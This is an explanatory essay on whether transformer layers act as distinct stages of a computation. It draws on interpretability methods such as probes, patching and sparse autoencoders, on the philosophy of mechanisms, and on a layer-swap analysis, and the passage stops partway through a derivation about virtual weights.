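# Do transformer layers mark the stages of a computation, or is the computation spread across them?

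## How a transformer layer works and how researchers look inside it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, which have the same design but different numbers learned in training. GPT-3, a 2020 model, has 96 layers. The layers run in a fixed order, which suggests that each may perform its own stage of the computation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have found evidence both for and against this idea.

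Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, finding Texas in one layer and Austin in a later one. It might instead have memorised the whole sentence, or it might build up both answers gradually over dozens of layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found signs that this model uses both a two-step route and a memorised shortcut, but the two steps need not correspond to two layers, because each could be spread across many.

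### From text to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. A lookup table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at a position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model uses them to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

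One such run is called a forward pass. The Dallas question is about what happens within a single pass, before the model writes any of its answer. If the model first writes "Dallas is in Texas", it has done the first step in its visible output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with no layers. The embedding would go straight to the unembedding, so the model would have only the current token to go on. At best, its predictions could match how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and anything more sophisticated has to come from the layers.

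A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors at every position, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position. At the final word "is", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "Dallas" and bring over information the model has already computed about Dallas.

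The second part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position by itself:

MLP(h) = W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2

The matrix W_1 expands the vector h into a list that is typically four times as long, whose entries are called neurons. A simple nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately (in the original transformer it sets negative values to zero), and W_2 shortens the list back to the length of h. The vectors b_1 and b_2 are constants. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MLPs as often retrieving facts, so if the model stores "Dallas is in Texas" in a particular place, an MLP is a reasonable place to look.

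### The residual stream

Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Write h_0 for the embedding, h_l for the vector at some position after layer l, and f_l for everything that layer l computes. Then

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

and, applying the rule from the first layer to the last one, L,

h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_L(h_(L-1))

The final state is the embedding plus the sum of all layer outputs. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The term f_l stands for two additions, because attention adds its output first and the MLP then works on the result. Through attention, f_l also depends on the vectors at earlier positions.

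In a plain feed-forward stack, h_l = f_l(h_(l-1)), so each layer replaces its input, and the tenth layer can use something from the second only if all seven layers in between have passed it on. In a transformer, information stays in the residual stream by default until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this removal in some neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so that they subtract what they detect.

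Because layers read from the stream and write to it by matrix multiplication, researchers can multiply the output weights of any layer by the input weights of any later one. Elhage and colleagues call the product virtual weights. It describes how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, however many layers stand between them. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one, and so do the neurons above. Layers can still keep some of their signals separate. *Talking Heads*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, traced a mechanism in two language models that suppresses chosen items from the context, and found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them.

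Each part of a layer rescales the stream before using it. This operation is called layer normalisation, and the scale depends on the whole vector. The sum above is still exact, but how much any one term affects a later layer, or the logits, depends on the size of all the others.

The sum shows what each layer adds but not what it responds to, so we can't tell from the sum whether the layers work in sequence or side by side. As an invented example, imagine a stream with three entries, for Dallas, Texas and Austin, which starts as (1, 0, 0). Layer 1 responds to Dallas by adding (0, 1, 0), and layer 2 responds to Texas by adding (0, 0, 1), so the stream ends as (1, 1, 1). Now change f_2 so that layer 2 responds to Dallas directly, as a memorised shortcut would. Every term in the sum stays the same. But in the two-step model layer 2 can do nothing without layer 1, while in the shortcut model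 the two layers could trade places without changing the result.

### A grid of layers and positions

Every token position has its own stream, so the computation runs over a grid, with layers going up and positions going across. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that MLPs process information within a position, while attention moves and processes it between positions. In a model that writes from left to right, attention draws only on the current position and earlier ones. Information can therefore move only to higher layers, at the same position or a later one.

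The best-understood example of information passing between layers this way uses two attention heads. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the likely next token is C. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token one position to the right, so the residual stream at C now carries information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer matches its query against that information, puts its attention weight on C and raises the logit of C. Elhage and colleagues call this later head an induction head. Among the small attention-only models they studied, induction heads appeared only in those with at least two layers.

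In the Dallas prompt, the model might retrieve Texas in the column above "Dallas" and then move that information to the column above "is". A layer is a row of this grid, and in one row the model may be retrieving a state in one column while it is still parsing the grammar in another. So layer 12 may do something different at each position.

### Features, and why single neurons rarely match them

To say that "Texas" is present somewhere in the grid, researchers look for a feature, which is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations (the vectors inside the model). A Texas feature would be a direction along which the stream points on text about Texas, and pushing the stream further that way should make Texas-related output more likely. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the concept and to have a causal effect. But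 a concept may not have a single direction, or any direction at all. In their example, researchers can use one direction to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also encode refusal in other ways, across several layers and components.

Neurons in real language models typically respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would fire for one thing, such as the colour red.

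Superposition can be illustrated in two dimensions with three features, each represented by an arrow of length one at 120 degrees to the others. If only the first feature is active, a reading along its own arrow gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A function that sets negative values to zero removes these false readings. But if two features are active at once, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme works only as long as features are rarely active together. This fits the results in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where small trained networks could represent more features than a linear model would when the features were sparse, though the features interfered with each other. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons responded to several features even though there were enough neurons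 for each feature to have its own.

### Reading the activations

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that takes a vector h from one place in the model, turns it into a much longer list z made up mostly of zeros, and rebuilds h from z by a matrix D whose columns are the candidate features. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. On the Dallas prompt, one of the few active entries might also be active on text about Texas.

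The main weakness of sparse autoencoders is that different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations well. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features. Features can also have unexpected exceptions. One that seems to stand for "starts with S" may stay inactive on the word "short", because a separate "short" feature has absorbed part of its direction. An ordinary sparse autoencoder also covers only one layer, which is partly why researchers built crosscoders, dictionaries of features that span several layers.

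A probe is simpler. The researcher picks a property, collects labelled examples and trains a small classifier, often a linear one, to predict the property from the model's activations. For instance, it might predict whether a word is a noun from its vector after layer 5. Some of a probe's success may come from the classifier rather than the model, so Hewitt and Liang, whose method Barez and colleagues describe, also train the classifier on random labels and compare the accuracy. A larger problem is that a model can carry information it never uses, so even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. In the invented example, a probe for Texas would succeed after layer 1 in both models, though only the two-step model needs Texas to reach Austin. The logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to intermediate vectors, has the same limit.

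### Changing the activations

Researchers have to interfere with a model to learn what it uses. Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with a neutral value such as its average over many texts, to see what changes. In the invented example, ablating layer 1 removes Austin from the two-step model but not from the shortcut model.

Ablations are harder to interpret in real models. If the answer stays the same after a component is ablated, the component may have contributed nothing, or it may have done work that another route also does. Barez and colleagues make this point about erasing a property from a vector, and it also applies to whole layers. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut alongside a two-step route, and ablating one of two such routes could be misleading because the other might still produce the answer.

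Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. A researcher could run the model on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, save the vector at some layer and position, put it into the same place in the Dallas run and see whether the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento. The size of the effect is

s = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M might be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".

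The result depends on what one copies and where, and it is easy to misread because the stream is a running sum. After layer 20, the stream contains everything the first 20 layers have added. If copying it changes the answer, the relevant information was in the stream by that point, but any one or more of those layers may have supplied it. The copied stream might contain only Oakland, leaving later layers to compute California. Copying the output of layer 20 alone is a narrower test, but it can fail to change the answer just because the other layers still add Texas.

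### Layers as stages, or computation spread over the stream

One view is that transformer layers are the stages of a computation. To find the capital of the state containing Dallas, one layer or a few adjacent layers would turn Dallas into Texas, and a later layer would turn Texas into Austin. At some depth between them, the model would have computed Texas but not yet started computing Austin. This view is natural because the layers run in a fixed order, and in the induction circuit a later component does depend on the output of an earlier one.

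In the rival picture, the computation is spread across many layers, each of which adds a little to the representations of Texas and Austin in the residual stream. The layers that contribute to Texas overlap heavily with those that contribute to Austin, so the boundary between layer 14 and layer 15 doesn't mark a step in the computation. The additive rule fits this picture because a later layer can draw on any earlier one, and small contributions in the same direction add up without any single layer having to finish a step.

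The update equation allows layers to mark stages, the computation to be spread across them, or a mixture of the two. For example, a model's representation of Austin could depend on its representation of Texas, but each could still be built over ten layers, with Austin starting to form when Texas is only half formed.

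## What makes a sequence of parts into stages of a mechanism

Such a model would work out Austin from Texas, but no layer boundary would separate one step from the next. Whether the model has stages depends on what a stage is. Philosophers of science have worked on a version of this question since the 1990s, mostly with examples from biology. The new mechanists among them hold that scientists in many fields explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it.

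### Entities, activities and their order

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as organised entities and activities that are "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". Entities are things such as molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding or diffusing. One of their examples is the rise in voltage at a nerve ending when an electrical signal arrives. In the set-up, sodium channels in the cell membrane are closed. The arriving charge repels positively charged parts of a channel protein, which rotate and open a pore. Other parts of the protein then bend into the pore and make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow into the cell. The termination condition is the higher sodium level and voltage inside the cell.

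If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity by which one stage produces the next. Machamer and colleagues call this productive continuity, and they regard an explanation as having a gap where scientists can't name the activity. A list of the layers where a probe finds Texas and the layers where it finds Austin would have such a gap, because it gives A and B without the arrow. Zednik (2011) notes that cognitive scientists usually treat regularities in behaviour as things to explain, and a regular rise in a probe's accuracy from layer to layer needs explaining too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, see the field shifting its attention from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

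According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), one could in principle write out a whole language model as a function composed of transformations across its layers, but this alone would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a given context. A mechanistic explanation also has to identify the parts that matter, how they interact causally and how they are organised.

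Organisation separates a mechanism from an aggregate, in which the whole is just the sum of its parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass stays the same when its grains are swapped, with a mantle clock, which can't be expected to keep time if its parts are swapped. Craver's *Levels* (2015), which develops an idea from his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, lists order, rate and duration as the temporal side of organisation. He points out that rearranging a mechanism's parts and activities in space and time can make the phenomenon disappear.

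William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists look for the parts of a mechanism in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024; XAI is short for explainable AI) summarises their two strategies, decomposition and localization. Scientists can decompose a system by function, into the jobs it does, or by structure, into its physical parts. Localization then matches the jobs to the parts, which commits the scientist to showing that something in the system performs each job. For the Dallas prompt, a functional decomposition might give "find the state" and "find the state's capital", and a structural one gives layers, heads and neurons. Calling layers stages means claiming that the functional decomposition matches the structural one.

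Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen put more weight on how operations work together over time. Their 2005 definition, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), says that a mechanism performs its function "in virtue of its component parts, component operations, and their organization". That organisation can be cyclic, with the product of a later operation feeding back into an earlier one, so no operation is simply the first. Their "dynamic mechanistic explanation" combines a description of the parts with a mathematical model of how the parts' activity changes over time. In *From Reactive to Endogenously Active Dynamical Conceptions of the Brain*, they criticise the habit of treating the brain as a reactive mechanism, set going by sensory input.

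A transformer's forward pass is reactive in this sense, because the prompt starts it and no layer feeds back into an earlier one. A cycle appears only when the model generates text. If the model writes out its reasoning, all its layers run for every token, so they all take part in every written step. The question of whether layers are stages therefore makes sense only within a single pass.

### Four tests for a stage

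These accounts suggest that a stage should do distinct work, produce something a later step needs, come before that step in an order that can't be reversed without loss, and play the same role across many inputs. The philosophers support some of these tests more strongly than others.

The requirement that each stage do distinct work has the firmest support. Machamer and colleagues tell activities apart by features such as their location, rate and duration and the kinds of entities that engage in them, and Bechtel and Richardson's functional decomposition depends on being able to name separate jobs. But two stages can do the same kind of work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an activity can occur again at another temporal stage of a mechanism. For example, a model could look up two facts in a row, and these lookups could count as two stages because the first goes from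 Dallas to Texas and the second from Texas to Austin.

Machamer and colleagues also support the idea that a stage supplies a product, since they say that activities yield new products and states of affairs. To show that a later step needs the product, however, researchers have to know what would happen without it. This requirement comes from the interventionist view of causation associated with the philosopher James Woodward, on which one component causes another if changing the first would change the second. Activation patching of the model's representation of Texas is one way to make such a change.

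A backup route, such as a memorised shortcut to Austin, complicates this test. Craver describes a component as necessary within a set of parts that together suffice for the phenomenon, but allows that another set could also produce it. So it's better to check the effect on the step that is supposed to use Texas than to check only the final answer.

Craver uses rearrangement to distinguish mechanisms from aggregates. The order test extends this idea to decide whether two neighbouring parts are separate stages, a use his argument does not itself support. Machamer and colleagues allow the stages of a mechanism to form forks and joins as well as lines, and two branches of a fork can both be real stages without either having to come first. The test therefore applies only when one step uses the product of another. Even then, moving a layer could damage a model simply because the layer now receives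 inputs unlike those it received in training.

None of the philosophers' definitions requires a stage to play the same role over many inputs. Machamer and colleagues do require regularity, but they mean that a mechanism works "always or for the most part in the same way under the same conditions", and two different prompts are not the same conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stuart Glennan and others later adopted a minimal definition that drops even this requirement in order to include mechanisms that work only once. By that definition, a step could be a stage in the model's processing of one prompt even if it never occurred again.

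Claims about layers still need the test. Calling layer 15 "the layer that retrieves states" describes what the layer does in general, which one prompt can't establish. Machamer and colleagues give a similar case from molecular biology. In most organisms the order is DNA → RNA → protein, but in retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein, so each sequence holds only within its own scope. Likewise, a correct account of how a model answers about Dallas might fail for a city whose state capital the model has memorised directly.

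A part's role also depends on what one wants to explain. The same layer might be a stage in naming capitals but contribute nothing recognisable to finding a rhyme. Craver quotes the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who says that a view of what a system is doing supplies the criteria for what counts as one of its parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) includes the study of a model's behaviour in the search for mechanisms, because researchers need to identify and describe a phenomenon before they can look for what produces it.

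### The order of layers and the order of steps

Because influence passes only from earlier layers to later ones, layer order is a causal order, and it runs from a set-up (the prompt and the trained weights) to a termination condition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the network's probability distribution over next tokens as the thing to explain, which makes that distribution a natural end point. But the order of layers settles only which operations could depend on which others. Whether they do is a separate matter. If we count the attention part and the MLP of each layer as separate depths, then for two operations a and b

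b uses what a produced ⇒ depth(a) < depth(b)

and the implication doesn't run the other way.

Suppose a model finds Texas in layer 5, recognises in layer 6 that the question is about a capital, and combines the two in layer 7 to get Austin. Layer 7 needs both results, but the first two operations don't depend on each other. Training could just as well have put them in the opposite order or in the same layer. The longest chain in which each operation uses the previous one's result has two members, so the model takes two sequential steps even though it uses three layers. GPT-3's 96 layers have 192 attention and MLP parts, far more than the two steps this question seems to need.

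One step can also span several layers. If layers 10 to 19 each add a tenth of the Texas vector, none of them is the stage that finds Texas. Craver treats the current through an ion channel, such as the sodium channel, as an aggregate because it is the sum of the charges that individual ions carry. No single ion is a stage of the mechanism, but the flow as a whole has to come after the pore opens. Similarly, the ten layers could be roughly interchangeable even if the whole group has to come before the step that uses Texas. The comparison is inexact because each layer responds to a stream that earlier layers have already changed.

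This creates a difficulty for the many mechanists who, following Herbert Simon, look for nearly decomposable parts, whose components interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside. Ten layers that add to the representation of Texas in parallel might hardly interact with each other but interact strongly with the later layers that use it. Grouping layers by how strongly they interact could therefore miss this stage, which grouping them by their shared product would find.

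A single layer may also contain pieces of several steps, since it works at every token position and its heads and neurons can do unrelated jobs. Craver gives the example of dividing his dog Spike into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections of about equal length. This division is legitimate but useless for biology, because the parts don't correspond to anything Spike does. Layer boundaries could likewise be real in the architecture but unrelated to the function.

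A model can have stages even if its computation changes gradually. According to Machamer and colleagues, the steps of the sodium channel are more accurately a continuous process, which biologists divide into stages for convenience. So Texas and Austin could overlap for several layers and still belong to separate stages, provided that the computation of Austin uses Texas. The description becomes less useful as the overlap grows. If both grew together from the first layer to the last, and each small addition to Austin used the latest small addition to Texas, we would learn little from calling them two stages except that Austin depends on Texas.

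### Why the time per layer doesn't matter

Order, rate and duration all matter in a nerve cell, where a channel that opened too slowly would change the signal. A transformer, by contrast, computes the same probabilities on a slow chip as on a fast one, apart from small rounding differences. Rabiza explains this by treating a neural network as a mechanism whose components are medium-independent, meaning that their functions don't depend on the physical material that carries out the computation. He deliberately leaves out how a program runs on particular hardware, though he allows for exceptions where the hardware affects performance, such as a large language model on a smartphone.

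The milliseconds a chip spends on layer 12 don't help explain the function that a model computes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists measure how long a task takes under different conditions and infer its causal structure from the differences. Layer timings can't reveal a model's steps in this way, because a standard transformer passes each token through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. The closest counterparts to duration and rate are the number of layers over which a representation grows and the amount that each layer adds. These are analogies, and the mechanists, writing about biology, don't give a rule for applying them.

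### Stages and levels

Researchers often call the later layers of a network "higher", which makes it easy to confuse sequence with composition. Craver recommends asking, whenever someone talks of levels, which things they are ranking and by what relation. In levels of processing, one unit is upstream or downstream of another. Visual information passes from the retina to the visual cortex, for example, and people call the cortex a higher level. In levels of mechanisms, the relation is between part and whole. An item is at a lower level than a mechanism if what the item does is a component of what the mechanism does.

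Layer 5 comes before layer 30 but isn't part of it. A lower level of composition than the model answering the question is the operation that finds Texas, and below that are the heads and neurons that carry it out. Those heads and neurons may all lie at the same depth or be spread over many depths.

An upstream stage causes changes in a downstream one, but a part doesn't cause the activity of its whole in the same way. In Craver's example, the coordinated movements of a heart's chambers make up its beating but don't cause it. This distinction affects what an experiment can show. If a researcher ablates a head in layer 5 and the output of layer 30 changes, this is evidence that the head influences the later layer. A change in the output of layer 5 itself shows very little, because that output is a sum that includes the head's output.

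"Level" has further senses that should be kept apart. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish levels of computational organisation, starting with features. These levels have no fixed relation to depth. The senses are particularly easy to mix up in image networks. A line in a picture can be part of a curve, while the neurons that detect lines are upstream of those that detect curves, and both sets are components of the network that classifies the picture. *Levels of Organization* goes further than Craver and argues that even his limited notion of levels is fundamentally problematic, and that scale and composition can explain the same things. For transformers, "earlier" and "later" are enough to describe depth.

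### The case for and against calling layers stages

Rabiza uses image classifiers to make a strong case for stages in a network. In a convolutional network, each main layer slides small filters over an image or over the previous layer's output. He maps the vocabulary of Machamer and colleagues directly onto such a network. The set-up includes the parameters and the input image. The intermediate activities are filtering, applying a nonlinear function and pooling (merging the outputs of neighbouring neurons). The termination condition is the list of class probabilities. Earlier layers detect edges and lines, and later ones detect more complex and abstract shapes.

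His main evidence is a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, who analyzed how an image classifier, InceptionV1, detects curves. They sorted neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families and traced the weights between them. Simple filters fed detectors of rudimentary lines, which fed detectors of lines and early curves, which fed the curve detectors. The researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand to reproduce these families and connections. The handmade curve detectors responded to artificial images much as the trained ones did.

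This is good evidence for stages, since each family has a function we can name and the later families use what the earlier ones produce. But the stages are families of neurons that happen to be in particular layers, and the rest of each layer may do something else. Rabiza stresses that such circuits emerge in training and are not designed modules. InceptionV1 also lacks a residual stream, so its layers must build on the output of the layers just before them.

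Rabiza's example from language models supports his wider argument about decomposition, but not the claim that the parts form a sequence of stages. The example is a 2023 Anthropic study in which Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, and activating them had predictable effects on the output. The study identifies parts at a single depth but doesn't show which parts have to work before others. Studies of whole transformers would give more direct support. Bau Lab's *Transformer Stages* describes one as finding four characteristic stages of inference, though each stage spans several layers.

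*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, however, warns that the obvious structural components of neural networks often don't correspond neatly to functional roles. Its examples are neurons, parameters and attention heads, but whole layers seem even less likely to have one role each, because a layer contains many heads and thousands of neurons. Transformers are trained to make good predictions, and that objective doesn't favour finishing one job before the next layer begins.

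In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue more broadly that the divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. A list that gives each layer one job could have this fault even if every entry were correct. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some critics similarly worry that mechanistic explanation itself suggests "a stepwise machine, with localized parts performing largely dissociable functions", and that this picture misses how the parts of a complex system interact.

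These objections are much stronger against identifying stages with layers than against the idea of stages itself. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes causal abstraction, a theory on which a simple causal model can faithfully simplify a more detailed one. The simple model for the Dallas prompt might have three variables, Dallas → Texas → Austin. The middle variable could correspond to a direction in the residual stream that a dozen layers help to build, at one token position or several. The simplification would be faithful if changing that direction had the effect on the Austin variable that the simple model predicts, whether or not a layer boundary fell between the two steps.

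## When the order of two layers matters

One test for a stage was whether we can swap it with the step that uses its output. For two transformer layers, we can calculate when swapping them changes the result.

### Swapping two layers on paper

Let x be the residual streams at all token positions, joined into one long vector so that the calculation covers attention as well as MLPs. Layer A adds A(x) to its input, and layer B adds B(x). If A runs first, B receives x + A(x), and the two layers together produce

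x + A(x) + B(x + A(x))

If B runs first, they produce

x + B(x) + A(x + B(x))

The results can differ only because the second layer receives an input that the first has changed. To estimate the size of the difference, we need each layer's matrix of derivatives, known as its Jacobian. The entry of J_B(x) in row i and column j is the rate at which the ith entry of B's output changes when the jth entry of x changes. For small changes in the input,

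B(x + A(x)) ≈ B(x) + J_B(x)A(x)

A(x + B(x)) ≈ A(x) + J_A(x)B(x)

Putting these into the two results and subtracting the second from the first leaves

(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ J_B(x)A(x) − J_A(x)B(x)

The first term is B's response to what A wrote, and the second is A's response to what B wrote. So order matters only to the extent that one layer reads what the other wrote. If each layer writes in directions that the other doesn't read, both terms are zero and the layers can be swapped.

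Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, prove this result for the attention part and the MLP of a single layer, assuming both are smooth functions. They also show that if we multiply both outputs by a small number τ, the difference is τ² times the expression above, plus a remainder of order τ³. Halving both updates therefore cuts the effect of a swap to about a quarter. Other things being equal, a model that makes many small updates should be less sensitive to swapping two layers than one that makes a few large ones.

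A swap can also hide a dependence, because the two terms can cancel. Suppose layer A adds 10% to a bank balance and layer B adds 20%. A balance of 100 becomes 132 in either order, even though the second layer also acts on what the first added. If both layers read the original balance instead, the result is 100 + 10 + 20 = 130, which reveals the dependence. In general, running A then B differs from running them in parallel by about J_B(x)A(x), with no second term to cancel it. Running two layers in parallel therefore tests more directly whether the later one uses the earlier one's output.

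### A serial, a parallel and a mixed case

The three-entry stream from the Dallas example has entries u for Dallas, v for Texas and w for Austin, and starts as (1, 0, 0). Layer A adds ReLU(u) to v, where ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Suppose first that layer B adds ReLU(v) to w, so that it computes Austin from Texas. If A runs first, the stream goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) and then to (1, 1, 1). If B runs first, v is still 0, so B adds nothing and the stream ends as (1, 1, 0). The formula gives the same difference. ReLU has no derivative at v = 0, but A can only raise v, so we can use the slope on the positive side, which is 1. Then J_B(x)A(x) is (0, 0, 1), and J_A(x)B(x) is zero because B(x) is zero.

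If B now adds ReLU(u) to w, as in the shortcut model, both orders end at (1, 1, 1), because neither layer reads the entry that the other changes. So the two layers work in parallel even though one runs after the other.

In a mixed case, B adds ReLU(u + v) to w, so w ends at 2 if A runs first and at 1 if B does. B can produce part of the Austin signal directly from Dallas, but the rest requires A to have supplied Texas first. Swapping the layers therefore weakens the signal but doesn't remove it, and a model with this design might still output "Austin".

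The formula is exact in these cases because ReLU is a straight line over the relevant range. It can fail when a layer has a threshold. If B adds ReLU(v − 0.5) to w, the slope of that function at v = 0 is zero, so the formula predicts that order makes no difference. But A raises v to 1, so w ends at 0.5 if A runs first and at 0 if B does. For large updates, researchers have to run the layers in both orders and compare the results.

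### A network as a collection of paths

If B is linear, applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding up. The output of A then B becomes

x + A(x) + B(x) + B(A(x))

Each term is a path through the two layers. The first skips both, the next two pass through one layer each, and the last passes through A and then B. All of B's dependence on A is in the last term. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, because each path can pass through the new layer or skip it, so L layers have 2^L paths.

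Veit, Wilber and Belongie applied this "unravelled view" to residual networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). Residual networks are image classifiers whose blocks add to a running state, as transformer layers do. They argued that such a network behaves more like an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are combined, than like one deep process. In their account, the paths are the members of the ensemble, and most of them don't strongly depend on one another.

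Their main evidence came from deleting and swapping parts of trained networks. They deleted single blocks from a 54-block residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared it with VGG, an older design in which each layer replaces its input. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its performance to chance. In the residual network, deleting a block had a noticeable effect only if the block shrinks the image, and even then the effect was modest. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs of blocks chosen at random.

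The error rose gradually as more blocks were deleted, reaching around 20% with ten gone, compared with the 6.1% Veit and colleagues give for the full model. They explain the resilience partly by the fact that shorter paths are more likely to survive. By their formula, deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves about a third of the paths that pass through five blocks, but fewer than one in 2,000 of those that pass through 27.

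Yet the number of surviving paths doesn't show whether the layers form a sequence. In the serial Dallas example, deleting A leaves two of the four paths, the same share as in the shortcut example, but only the shortcut model still reaches Austin. The network's resilience also has another explanation. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) contrasts the unravelled view with one in which successive blocks refine the same estimate, so removing one block loses only a small correction. In that case, the blocks could depend on each other even though the network still works after losing any one of them.

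Veit and colleagues also measured which paths matter in training. Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient, which measures how a small change at each point in the network would affect the error. The gradient passes backwards through the blocks. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, so more than 95% of the paths in the 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 blocks. To measure the gradient along a path of a given length, the researchers sent it backwards through that many randomly chosen blocks, bypassing the others. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. After they multiplied it by the number of paths of each length, almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

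They then retrained the network with 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each training step, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, which was not statistically significantly different from the full model's. This is good evidence that training doesn't need the longest paths, but the remaining paths are still long enough for many serial steps. A two-step answer needs a path through only two layers, and even the short paths in this network pass through at least five blocks.

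### Where the separate paths stop being exact

The expansion into separate paths is exact only for the linear parts of a network. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(t + c − 1), where t is 1 if an earlier layer has detected Texas and c is 1 if another has detected a question about a capital. The neuron outputs 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. The output depends on the combination, so we can't divide it into a Texas path and a capital path.

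*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the expansion to non-linear networks by replacing each block with a truncated Taylor series, an approximation built from the block's derivatives. This gives separate paths plus a remainder, which in general doesn't vanish however many terms are included. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that the remainder could be small in practice, but a sum of paths that comes close to a model's output can still leave out an interaction that matters for a particular answer.

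The expansion of the gradient, by contrast, is exact even for a non-linear network. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole stack is the product

(I + J_L) … (I + J_2)(I + J_1)

where I is the identity matrix and each J is a layer's Jacobian at the input that the layer actually received. Multiplying out the brackets gives exactly 2^L terms. So Veit and colleagues could measure the gradient along separate paths, even though the network's output isn't a sum of separate path outputs.

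Elhage and colleagues expanded attention-only transformers exactly by leaving out layer normalisation and holding the attention weights fixed, since the rest of an attention head is linear. The expansion captures how one head moves information that another head moves again. But in an induction head, the earlier head changes where the later head attends, and the expansion doesn't capture that dependence because it holds the attention weights fixed. When they ablated the paths that carry information through two heads in a small two-layer model, the effect was small, but they stressed that this didn't show heads rarely influence each other's attention.

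### Virtual weights

The path picture treats a link between layers 3 and 40 in the same way as one between layers 3 and 4. Virtual weights make such links explicit. For the MLPs of layers A and B, they are the product of the matrix W_1 with which B reads from the stream and the matrix W_2 with which A writes to it:

V = W_1^B W_2^A

Each entry connects one neuron in A to one neuron in B. If a neuron in A writes (0, 1, 0), the Texas direction, and a neuron in B reads with the weights (0, 2, 0), the entry is 2. If the neuron in B reads only the Dallas direction, the entry is 0. GPT-3's layers form 4,560 pairs that could be linked this way, and only 95 of those pairs are adjacent layers.

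Virtual weights also appear inside the order formula. Leaving out layer normalisation and the constants, and writing a for the activations of A's neurons, we get

J_B(x)A(x) = W_2^B D V a

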